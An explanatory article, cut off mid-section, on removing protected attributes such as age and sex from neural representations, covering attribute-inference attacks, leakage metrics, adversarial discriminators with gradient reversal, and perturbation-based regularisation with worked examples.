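# Removing protected attributes from neural representations: attribute discriminators, perturbation-based regularisation and their cost in accuracy

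## What can be read off a neural representation, and how is the leak measured?

A neural network trained for one task on data about people often encodes other facts about them in its internal representations. A network that grades written reviews may encode the writer's sex, and one that estimates a patient's risk may encode the patient's age. Anyone with access to these representations can try to infer such facts. Researchers call a fact that should stay hidden a protected attribute, and they have two main ways of hiding it. One trains the network against a second classifier, which is trained to predict the attribute. The other trains the network to give the same answer when its input or internal representations change slightly, which doesn't require specifying the attribute to hide.

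Suppose a shop's phone app asks customers for private written feedback, and a neural network predicts from the text how satisfied they are, from one to five. That prediction is the network's main task. An encoder E turns the text x into a fixed-length list of, say, 128 numbers, z = E(x), which is the representation (many papers just say "vector"). A classifier C then turns z into a score, y = C(z). The shop can put E on the customer's phone and C on its own server, so that the phone sends z and never sends the text. Engineers call this split inference. *DRAG* (2025), a paper on attacks against such systems, gives the motives as speed, battery life and privacy, since the cloud receives only numbers that no person can easily interpret. However, another classifier can often interpret them.

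### What an intruder needs

Suppose someone other than the customer gets z and wants to know whether the customer is over 45, which the text never mentions. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, consider an eavesdropper and the operator of the server, whom the customer may have no reason to trust. Someone could also get z from the vectors that companies may keep for search, monitoring and audits. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* that the access rules for those vectors can differ from the rules for the documents behind them.

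The attack is ordinary supervised learning. The intruder collects vectors from people whose age they already know and trains a classifier, called the attacker, to predict age from the vector. They then run it on the customer's vector.

Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, explains that an intruder who has the vectors also needs labels for the attribute to learn from and a join key that matches each label to the right vector. The key could be a customer number, a timestamp or even the order of the rows in two files. Samuelson writes for a company that is testing its own encoder and assumes that outsiders cannot run it. That may be fair for a firm that keeps the encoder on its own premises, but it fits the shop's app poorly, because the app puts the encoder on every customer's phone.

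An intruder who can run the encoder E does not need a join key. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes how the intruder can pass their own texts with known ages through E, which gives vectors already paired with the correct ages. The intruder does not need to know how E works inside, and their texts need not come from the same source as the customer's. In the paper's experiments, the intruder has half as many labelled examples as the network was trained on, so the scores describe a well-equipped intruder more than one with a few dozen examples.

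### Why the attribute is there at all

Protected attributes can be read off a representation partly because they correlate with the label. If older customers tend to give higher scores, a vector that reveals the score also reveals something about age, and this is hard to avoid in an encoder that does its main task well.

Correlation between the attribute and the task does not fully explain the leak, though, as Song and Shmatikov showed in 2019. They trained a small network on over 23,000 face photographs to predict gender, which it did with 90% accuracy. Gender and race were almost unrelated in those photographs (0.035 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). An attacker trained to predict race from the network's last hidden layer was right 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race.

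They called this overlearning. They then retrained the gender classifier on faces of a single race and attacked its vectors for test faces of four races. The attacker still scored between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on the training race. A list of forbidden attributes in the training data would not have helped, because race did not vary in that data.

To explain the leak, Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained to predict race, layer by layer, and found that their lower layers had learned very similar features early in training. This makes sense if low-level features of a face are useful for many tasks. They also conjecture that more varied training data increases the leak. With the same number of training images, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50, which is suggestive but far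 from proof.

More recent models also leak sex or gender. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that process brain scans, none of them trained to predict sex. A simple classifier read sex from their vectors with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the model and the dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on men and on women, so guessing gets 50%. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) covers systems that recognise people by their behaviour, such as the way they type. Every model leaked gender above chance across nine datasets, although the figure for typing and touchscreen data was only 62% to 69%. Some networks leak far more than others, so the choice of model and training probably matters a lot when building a defence.

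### Counting the leak

Suppose the intruder tests the age attacker on 1,000 of the shop's customers, 700 of whom are under 45. It gets 720 right, or 72%, which sounds like a serious breach. But a rule that ignores the vector and answers "under 45" every time gets 700 right. The score of that lazy rule is the majority-class baseline. Leakage is what the attacker adds to it:

leakage = attacker's accuracy − majority-class baseline = 72 − 70 = 2 percentage points.

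That is 20 customers in 1,000. The attacker in the face experiment was less accurate, at 62%, but its leakage was almost ten times as large, at 19.66 points. An accuracy figure is of little use without its baseline, which papers do not always subtract. Maheshwari and colleagues, for instance, use "leakage" to mean the attacker's raw accuracy, so the reader has to find the baseline and subtract it.

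Subtracting the baseline does not fix everything. Here are four ways an attacker could behave on the same 1,000 customers:

| Attacker | Over-45s it identifies (of 300) | Under-45s it mislabels (of 700) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "under 45" | 0 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 72% | 53% |
| Bold | 160 | 140 | 72% | 67% |
| Even-handed | 200 | 220 | 68% | 68% |

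The cautious and bold attackers have the same accuracy and leakage but pose quite different threats. The cautious one labels 20 people as over 45 and is right about all of them, so it exposes only those 20. The bold one exposes far more people but makes many mistakes. The even-handed attacker's accuracy is below the baseline, so the formula gives it a leakage of minus 2 points, yet it classifies people in each age group correctly about two times in three. A leakage of zero is therefore weak evidence that a vector holds no information about the attribute, at least when one value is much more common than the other.

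Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describes a similar problem with anonymised tables of personal data. Older measures used precision (how often the attack is right when it names a value) but not recall (how many people it names a value for). Using both reclassified over 25% of the attacks from safe to risky.

One standard repair is to test on equal numbers from each group, which makes the baseline obvious. Liu and colleagues did this with a language model that summarises hospital notes. With five recorded race groups of equal size, a guess is right 20% of the time, but a simple attacker using the averaged internal vectors was right about 32% of the time, even though the prompt contained no race field. For an attribute like age in years, guessing the most common value is not a useful baseline. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attack the running memory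 that some language models keep of a conversation in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They use the median of the training data as the guess to beat, and score only people the attacker has never seen. Samuelson also shuffles the labels to see how often chance alone would produce the same gap, which is sensible when the gap is two points.

A leakage figure also depends on the attacker that produced it. Maheshwari and colleagues use a two-layer classifier and add description length, which measures how hard it is for that classifier to reach a given accuracy. Liu and colleagues use both linear and two-layer attackers. A stronger attacker, or a new one trained after a defence is in place, may detect leakage that a weaker one missed.

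The choice of test data can also inflate the measured leak. Researchers had reported that simple classifiers could read a user's age, gender and education from the internal state of a chat model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reran the test using only the wording of the conversations and got 0.98 for age, matching the published figure, and 0.92 for gender, against the published 0.94. This weakens the evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. It matters less for privacy, because an eavesdropper who has the internal state but not the text can still learn the user's age. However, real customers may well give less away than these accuracies suggest, because language models wrote the conversations while playing users of a given age or gender. When the wording classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its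 accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

### Two attacks that are easy to confuse with this one

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in a dataset, usually a model's training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) links it partly to memorisation, since a model tends to behave differently on examples it has already seen. Attribute inference does not depend on memorisation, and it threatens anyone who later uses the app, including people whose data was not used in training. The defences also differ. A training method that limits the influence of any single record can protect people in the training data from membership inference but leave the app's users exposed to attribute inference, because the link between writing style and age comes from the population as a whole.

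Input reconstruction is more ambitious than attribute inference because it tries to recover the whole input. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that run their first few layers on the user's device and the rest on a server. The attacker is the server's operator, who knows the exact weights of the layers on the device. Starting from random word vectors, the operator runs them through those layers, measures how far the result is from the numbers the user sent, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the distance. After repeating this 2,000 times, the operator replaces each vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. On messages between patients and doctors, with an 8-billion-parameter model, this recovered over 99% of the text, which makes a separate attribute attacker unnecessary.

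The shop's app is probably a harder target than the system studied by Fan and colleagues. In their study, the user sends a separate vector for every word or piece of a word after only a few layers of processing, whereas the app sends a single list of 128 numbers for the whole message. But a vector that resists reconstruction can still leak an attribute. In Samuelson's tests on images of handwritten digits, an attempt to rebuild the images did no better than guessing the average image, while an attacker on the same kind of vectors scored 35 points above the baseline at telling odd digits from even ones. A vendor has no reason to exaggerate this leak. It is also to be expected, because the encoder's main task was to recognise the digit, which determines whether it is odd.

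### When the text is already public

All of this assumes that the vector is the intruder's best source. If the customer posts the same complaint on a public website, hiding their age in the vector does little to protect it, because a language model can guess it from the text. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o correctly guessed attributes such as age, gender, income and location from synthetic comments 71% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%, and neither model is recent any more. These averages also need to be compared with a baseline. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the much newer Kimi K2.6 guessed users' demographics from their conversations and beat the majority-class baseline only for gender and English proficiency. An intruder who knows the person's name can do better by searching.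 Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that assembles a personal profile from public traces in under ten minutes and for less than $3, with over 90% of the facts correct. Even text that an assistant writes on someone's behalf can reveal something sensitive about them, as when a hotel booking asks for a fridge for medical supplies. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, told GPT-6.1-Sol to protect the user's privacy, and it never named the sensitive attribute in its replies. But a second model that saw only the incoming request and the reply had the right answer among its top three guesses 25 percentage points more often than when the assistant knew nothing sensitive.

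## How does training against one discriminator per attribute work?

In the shop example, the intruder trains a classifier to predict a customer's age from the vector. The shop can train the same kind of classifier first, while its encoder is still learning, and keep changing the encoder until the classifier predicts age poorly. Researchers call the classifier a discriminator and the method adversarial training. To hide age, sex and location, the shop would usually train three discriminators, one for each attribute, that all take the same vector as input.

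### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than its use for privacy. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace it to Schmidhuber's 1991 work on learning codes whose parts are independent of one another. The form that most papers now use comes from domain adaptation, which means making a classifier work on data unlike its training data, such as reviews of kitchen appliances when the labelled reviews are of books. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, added a second classifier that predicts which kind of data an input comes from, and trained the encoder to make it fail. They reasoned that a classifier should carry over from books to appliances if it relies on features that look the same in both.

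Edwards and Storkey replaced the data source with a personal attribute, using gender in US census records and race in hospital records. They called the result a censored representation. They cared mostly about fairness, so they measured the difference in average prediction between groups, which doesn't show how well an attacker could recover the attribute from the vector.

### The objective

Let z = E(x) be the vector, as before, and L_task the main classifier's loss, a number that is large when its prediction is bad. Discriminator i predicts attribute i from z, and L_i is its loss. For attributes with a few possible values the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. That comes to 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 4.6 for 1%. With N protected attributes, the parts of the network have these goals:

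encoder and main classifier: minimise L_task − (λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_N L_N)

discriminator i: minimise L_i

Each L_i appears in both lines with opposite signs. Training updates each discriminator's weights to reduce its loss and the encoder's weights to increase that same loss, as far as the main task allows. The adversarial weight λ_i sets how strongly hiding attribute i counts against the main task. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) wrote the objective, with this sum over attributes, as a single min-max expression in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*. *FedAU2* (2025) applies the single-attribute version to recommender systems.

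Edwards and Storkey point out that without L_task there would be a trivial solution in which the encoder gives everyone the same vector, which hides everything but is useless. L_task penalises this solution, but a very large λ can outweigh the penalty.

There is also a limit to how far hiding an attribute can raise the discriminator's loss. Suppose 30% of the shop's customers are over 45 and z reveals nothing about age. The best a discriminator can do is predict a 30% probability for every customer, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If L_age rises above 0.61, the discriminator is doing worse than the base rate, and the encoder is benefiting from a bad discriminator rather than from hiding age.

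### One training step

The shop needs training reviews that come with a score and also with the writer's age, sex and location, since each discriminator learns from labels. One step on a batch of such reviews goes like this:

1. The encoder turns each review into a vector. The main classifier predicts the score from it, and each discriminator predicts its own attribute from the same vector.
2. The training software compares the predictions with the labels and computes L_task and every L_i.
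3. It then works backwards from each loss to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The main classifier and the discriminators change their weights so as to lower their own losses, as in ordinary training.
4. On its way back from discriminator i to the encoder, the gradient passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ_i. The encoder adds up the main-task gradient and the reversed ones and takes its step.

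With θ for the encoder's weights and μ for the learning rate, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ₁ ∂L₁/∂θ − … − λ_N ∂L_N/∂θ).

The gradient reversal layer first appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It has no weights, leaves the vector z unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. Ganin and colleagues describe it with two equations that no real function can satisfy together, R(z) = z and dR/dz = −1 (for a vector, the negative identity matrix). The layer lets ordinary training software run the adversarial training in one pass. In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which presents a related method, replacing a three-step procedure with the layer removed one setting and gave about the same performance.

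Raff and Sylvester (2018) explain in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* that if the discriminator were simply trained to be wrong, the network could meet that goal by predicting the attribute perfectly and flipping the answer in its second-to-last layer. The main classifier could then still use the attribute. With the gradient reversal placed between the encoder and the discriminator, the discriminator's own layers keep learning to predict the attribute correctly.

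If λ sits inside the reversal layer, it affects only the encoder. If it multiplies the discriminator's loss, as in the equations of Ganin and colleagues, it also scales the discriminator's updates. With plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.001 would then make the discriminator learn at a thousandth of the speed. Ganin and colleagues avoided this in their image experiments by fixing λ at 1 for the discriminator's update.

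### A small update by hand

Suppose the vector has only two units, the shop wants to predict only whether a customer is satisfied, and age (over 45 or not) is the only protected attribute. Unit 1 is useful for predicting satisfaction. Unit 2 can be used to predict age, and it also helps a little with satisfaction, because older customers tend to be more satisfied.

The main classifier computes 1 × unit 1 + 0.4 × unit 2, and the discriminator computes 1.4 × unit 2. Each turns its result into a probability with the logistic function. A satisfied customer over 45 has the vector (1, 1), so both results are 1.4 and both classifiers give the right answer a probability of 80.2%.

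For classifiers of this kind, the gradient on a unit is minus the missing probability, here 0.198, times the weight on that unit. The main task's gradient is therefore −0.198 on unit 1 and −0.079 on unit 2, and the discriminator's is 0 and −0.277. Real training changes the encoder's weights, but treating the units as if they could move directly, with a learning rate of 1, gives

new unit 1 = 1 + 0.198

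new unit 2 = 1 + 0.079 − 0.277 λ.

| λ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Probability of "satisfied" | Probability of "over 45" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 83% | 81% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 82% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.20 | −1.69 | 63% | 9% |

At λ = 0.1 the step makes the customer's age slightly easier to read, because the main task's effect on unit 2 outweighs the discriminator's. The step makes age harder to read only when λ is above about 0.29, which is the main classifier's weight on the unit divided by the discriminator's (0.4 / 1.4). If the main task did not use unit 2, any λ above zero would make age harder to read.

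At λ = 10 the discriminator assigns the right answer a probability of only 9%, but the defence has not removed the age information. By symmetry, a dissatisfied customer under 45 who started at (−1, −1) ends up at (−1.20, 1.69). The two customers were 2 apart on unit 2 and are now 3.38 apart, with the signs swapped, so any classifier that learned the new signs could tell them apart more easily than before. Performance on the main task has also dropped.

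### One discriminator for each attribute, or one for all?

Li and colleagues give each attribute its own small network with one hidden layer. Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues do the same in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) to hide gender and age in systems that recommend music and films. Separate networks let them treat gender as a category and age as a number, with a different loss for each. A hospital model in *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022) also uses separate discriminators, three in total.

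The alternative to separate discriminators is a single network with several outputs. *FairEnc* (2026), a model that detects the eye disease glaucoma, uses shared layers followed by one linear output per attribute. *MAPPING* (2024), a method for graph data, also uses one network and averages the attributes' losses. Sharing layers probably saves only a little computation, because discriminators tend to be much smaller than the encoder. The drawback is that the same layers must serve every attribute, and plain averaging gives all the attributes equal weight.

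Neither layout covers combinations of attributes. For example, with four equal groups (young women, young men, older women, older men), a unit could be 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. The unit wouldn't help a discriminator predict age or sex, but it would raise the chance of guessing someone's exact group from 25% to 50%. Such leaks seem to happen in practice. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) tested a method with one discriminator per attribute and found that it hid each attribute fairly well but still leaked a significant amount of information about the combined groups.

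*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) describes both treating the attributes independently and training a discriminator on their combinations. Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, two age bands and five countries make 20 groups, and ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024, many of which would have hardly any training examples.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, have a more basic complaint about separate discriminators, which is that their gradients may pull the encoder in conflicting directions. They retested the approach of Escobedo and colleagues on film ratings, and their numbers support the complaint only in part. With one type of recommender, the balanced accuracy of attackers fell by 21 points when the method hid gender alone, by 25 with gender and age, and by only 7 with occupation added. That looks like conflict. With the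 type of recommender for which Escobedo and colleagues designed the method, the falls were 8, 27 and 23 points, which doesn't. (The figures are averages over different sets of attributes, so the comparison is rough.)

The reported loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies a lot between teams. In the same retest by Yu and colleagues, the share of users whose top ten recommendations contained a film they went on to choose fell from 9.2% to between 4.4% and 4.7%, whether the method hid one, two or three attributes. Escobedo and colleagues, using the same film dataset and the same type of recommender, lost only about 2% of their ranking score. The two teams measured accuracy differently, and their tuning may well have differed too, since Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

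Another option is to hide the attributes one at a time, though Yu and colleagues warn that removing one may bring back another. *RAID* (2025) nevertheless found that its own sequential method hid age and gender better than simultaneous discriminators did.

### Choosing λ

Published values of λ vary widely. Li and colleagues set every λ to 0.001, Raff and Sylvester used 100, and Escobedo and colleagues went up to 800. A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the sizes of the losses it balances, and Escobedo and colleagues give this as the reason for their large values. A λ from one paper is therefore no guide to a different network.

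In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 by the formula λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. They started λ low so that a discriminator that had not learned anything yet would have little effect on the encoder.

With several attributes, the λs also interact. Escobedo and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of six values for gender and six for age, then trained a new attacker on each finished model. On film data, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell from 69.8% with no protection to 57.1% at the best setting, where both λs were 400. Raising the gender λ to 600 or more made gender easier to recover, while recommendations got steadily worse as both λs rose. Escobedo and colleagues speculate that the discriminators' gradients had begun to steer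 the encoder's updates. Overshooting, as in the λ = 10 row above, would produce similar results, though this is a guess.

Raff and Sylvester, by contrast, report that any λ between 50 and 2,000 works equally well. However, on census data their network had a gap of 0.0000 between the groups' average predictions and a perfect 1.0000 for giving similar people similar predictions. A network that gave everybody the same answer would get exactly those scores. If that is what happened, λ made no difference because there was no information about the protected attribute left to remove.

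### Why the training is unstable

In ordinary training, the developer can watch a single loss go down. Here the encoder and the discriminators each change the problem the other is solving, and Edwards and Storkey offer no guarantee that training will converge. They describe the difficulty as one of balance, because the encoder's gradients are weak if the discriminator is too good and uninformative if it is too bad.

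The reversed gradient is proportional to the probability that the discriminator did not give to the right answer. A discriminator that correctly identifies a customer's age with 99.9% confidence therefore passes back almost no gradient, even though the leak is then at its worst. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) lists this vanishing gradient as a weakness of gradient reversal. The push on the encoder is strongest when the discriminator is confidently wrong. In the two-unit example, the missing probability after the λ = 10 step is 0.91, so if the discriminator were not updated, the next push on unit 2 would be 12.8, compared with 2.8 for the first. The encoder would keep moving in a direction that had already fooled the discriminator.

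Developers have several ways of dealing with this:

- **Capping the gradient.** *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes a limit on the size of the discriminator's gradient, so that one unusual example cannot throw the training off.
- **Rewarding uncertainty instead of error.** In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), the encoder gains when the discriminator's answer is close to a coin flip, so it has no reason to make the discriminator confidently wrong. Training with an age and a gender discriminator together protected both attributes best in that paper.
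- **Changing the pace of each side.** Edwards and Storkey update the encoder and the discriminator in turns. They also tried skipping the discriminator's turn when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's when it was below 60%, which sometimes helped. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) updates both sides through a reversal layer but gives the discriminator a learning rate five times the encoder's.

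Enlarging the discriminator has had mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets and then trained attackers to recover the protected attribute. They measured the leak as the gap between the attackers' accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. Their standard discriminator had 300 hidden units. For gender, the best larger size was 8,000 units, which cut the leak from 8.5 points to 5.4. For age, 500 units cut it from 7.3 to 4.3, but 5,000 raised it to 10.2. For race, no larger size did better than 300.

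They also tried several discriminators for the same attribute, each with a different random start, an idea that *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) took further. Five discriminators cut the leak of race from 6.0 points to 4.8. With ten, the network failed to learn the main task. The same happened with a single discriminator at λ = 5, when the network did no better than chance at telling positive tweets from negative ones. The encoder would also receive ten reversed gradients if each discriminator targeted a different attribute, so protecting ten attributes will probably require a smaller λ for each.

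### Three discriminators on Trustpilot reviews

Li and colleagues probably ran the first test with several discriminators at once, on a task close to the shop example. They took English-language reviews from the site Trustpilot, 10,000 from each of five countries (the US, the UK, Germany, Denmark and France), and trained a network to predict each review's rating from one to five. The protected attributes were the writer's sex, age (over 45 or under 35) and country. They split the data into ten parts and used each part in turn as the test set.

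The table gives the rating's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and each discriminator's accuracy on test reviews, all in per cent.

| Discriminators that the encoder trained against | Rating F1 | Age | Sex | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Age | 40.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Sex | 39.9 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Location | 40.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 22.1 |
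| All three | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 |
| *Majority-class baseline* | | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 |

Protection did not reduce rating accuracy, though with an F1 of 40 there was little to lose. In a second test, on labelling words by part of speech, accuracy rose. On African-American English from song lyrics, subtitles and tweets, which the network had not trained on, it went from 71.7% to 77.0% with discriminators for sex and age. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversarial loss acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from overfitting to quirks of its training data. That is plausible because the dataset for this task had only 600 sentences, on top of some pre-training.

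Even a λ of 0.001 had an effect. In the two-unit example, a tiny λ fails only because the revealing unit helps with the main task. If a writer's country barely helps predict the rating, training on the main task does little to preserve information about country, and the small pressure to remove it adds up over thousands of steps.

The three discriminators together cut the leakage of sex, which was small to begin with, from 4.6 points above the baseline to 0.2. They cut the leakage of location from 33.4 points to 8.1, but that of age only from 7.5 to 4.0. A discriminator for age alone cut the leakage of age to 3.3 points, and the other two did almost as much. Training against sex alone cut it to 4.0 points (61.8% accuracy), the same as training against all three, and training against location alone cut it to 4.4 (62.2%). Li and colleagues take this to mean that age is related to the other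 attributes.

However, protecting one attribute can widen the gap in predictions for another. When Raff and Sylvester protected only race in hospital records, the gap between men's and women's average predictions grew from 4.6 points to 7.1. Protecting only gender widened the gap between races from 4.2 points to 7.9. They attribute this to the network relying more on one useful cue when it loses another. Protecting both attributes cut both gaps to about 0.3 points, while accuracy fell from 62.9% to 59.8%.

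The Trustpilot results for location are puzzling. Training against the location discriminator alone reduced the score for predicting location to 22.1%, almost the baseline, but with the other two discriminators added it was still 28.1%. The choice of test reviews can't explain a six-point gap, because the sampling error with 50,000 reviews is about 0.2 points. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the gap could still be due to chance in training.

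Conflicting gradients may explain why the three discriminators together hid location less well than a single one did. All three reversed gradients act on the same vector, and a change that hides a writer's country may make their age or sex easier to predict, so training reaches a compromise. Location had by far the most leakage to remove, so the compromise would affect it most. This is consistent with sex and age coming within a point of their single-discriminator results. But Li and colleagues gave all three attributes the same λ, and a larger one for location might have closed the gap. Experiments by Escobedo and colleagues suggest that the best λ for one attribute depends on the others, which is a reason to tune them together.

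The difference may also come from how accuracy was measured. The accuracies in the table come from the discriminators that the encoder trained against. Li and colleagues' poster calls these the attacker, but a real intruder would train a new classifier on the finished vectors, and Elazar and Goldberg criticised the paper for not doing so. The location discriminator may have ended training as a better classifier when it was trained alongside the others. In that case, 28.1% and 22.1% would reflect two discriminators of different quality, and the vector with the lower score would not necessarily be safer.

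## How does perturbation-based regularisation work, and why might it hide an attribute?

Gradient reversal needs training reviews labelled with the writer's age, sex or location. A shop may not have those labels, and customers who worry about privacy are unlikely to supply them. Perturbation-based regularisation does not need them. It trains the network to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. This is meant to stop the network relying on faint clues, some of which may be about the writer.

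Confusingly, researchers call one form of this "adversarial training" too. In gradient reversal, the opponent is the discriminator. Here the opponent is a small change to the input, which the training software works out afresh for each example so as to make the network's answer as wrong as possible. It has no weights of its own, and age plays no part in choosing it. If θ stands for the network's weights, J for the main task's loss, r for the change and ε for the largest change allowed, the training aims for this:

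choose θ to minimise the average over training examples of [ the largest J(x + r, y) that any r within ε can cause ]

### Finding the worst small change

Let x be the list of numbers that enters the network. For a photograph, these are the pixel values. For a review, they are the numbers that represent its words, because a word itself can't change by 0.1. Suppose the perturbation r can change each number by at most ε, which is called a max-norm limit.

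If the network were a single weighted sum, w·x, the change would add w·r to it. Each input number contributes its weight times its own change, so the biggest possible increase comes from moving every number by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

r = ε sign(w), which adds ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The total grows with the number of inputs. With 128 inputs and weights of typical size 0.5, changing each input by only 0.01 shifts the total by 0.64. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts this as the reason even a simple linear model can be fooled if its input is long enough.

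A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but for a small change its loss is roughly J(x) + g·r, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The same reasoning then gives

r = ε sign(g).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is fast because it needs only one backward pass, like those used in training, extended to compute the gradient with respect to the input. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs altered by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

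The linear approximation is a weak point because a single step can miss the worst change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one. A common remedy is projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each and moves the result back inside the limit if it leaves.

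The training software then mixes the loss on the original example with the loss on the altered one:

L = (1 − α) J(x, y) + α J(x + r, y)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Training pairs the altered example with the original label, so the network learns to ignore the change.

### A worked example

For example, a logistic model with weights (2, −1) receives the input (1, 1), whose correct label is 1. The logit, the weighted sum before the logistic function, is 2 − 1 = 1. The model gives the correct label a probability of 73.1%, so the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

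The gradient of the loss on the input, calculated as in the gradient reversal example, is −0.269 × (2, −1) = (−0.538, +0.269). The perturbation uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.1 it is (−0.1, +0.1). The altered input is (0.9, 1.1), and its logit is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7.

| Change to the input (1, 1) | Logit | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
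| Random, +0.1 or −0.1 on each number (average of the four cases) | 1.0 | 72.9% | 0.318 |
| Fast gradient sign, (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.7 | 66.8% | 0.403 |

Random changes of the same size barely raise the loss, because they help in some cases and hurt in others. The gradient-sign change raises the loss by 0.09. With α = 0.5, the combined loss is (0.313 + 0.403) / 2 = 0.358.

The logit fell by 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 1). For any model of this kind with label 1, the worst-case logit is

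w·x − ε (|w₁| + |w₂|).

So every weight adds to the loss, whatever its sign, and training favours keeping a weight only if the input behind it reduces the loss by more than the weight adds. Most of the argument for privacy depends on this effect.

### Virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels at all

The fast gradient sign method needs no age labels, but it does need the main-task label, since g is the gradient of the loss for the right answer. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement in *Virtual Adversarial Training* by looking for the r that most changes the network's prediction when added to x. This search doesn't use the right answer, so the shop could also use the thousands of messages that nobody has scored.

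They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Call it D(r). The penalty is the average of D at the worst r, over labelled and unlabelled examples alike:

L = J on the labelled examples + α × average of D(r_worst)

Finding r_worst is harder than before. D is zero when r is zero and can't go below that, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. A gradient step from that point has no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. Near zero, D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the one in which D curves upwards most steeply (the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue). Computing H for a large input would be very slow, so they approximate:

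1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance along d (they use 0.000001) and compute the gradient of D there. This gradient is close to a multiple of Hd, and multiplying by H turns a vector towards the direction of steepest curvature.
3. Rescale the result to length ε. This is the perturbation r.
4. Compute D(r) and update the weights to reduce it, treating r as fixed.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 can give a better answer, but Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough. The method takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

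In the logistic example, starting from d = (1, 0), one round gives the direction (0.89, −0.45), which is parallel to the weights (2, −1). A starting direction perpendicular to the weights would produce no result, but a random draw is almost never perpendicular. With ε = 0.1, now a limit on the length of r, the logit moves by 0.22. Whether it moves up or down depends on the starting direction, but the penalty is about 0.005 either way. This method therefore penalises even changes that would improve the answer, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only changes that worsen it.

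Unlike a discriminator, this penalty tends to improve accuracy. On 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.11% with no perturbations, 0.84% with random ones and 0.64% with virtual adversarial ones. With only 100 labelled digits plus unlabelled ones, the error rate was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. If this kind of training also hid attributes, it would protect privacy with little or no loss of accuracy, which probably explains much of its appeal.

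### Why it might hide an attribute, and why it might not

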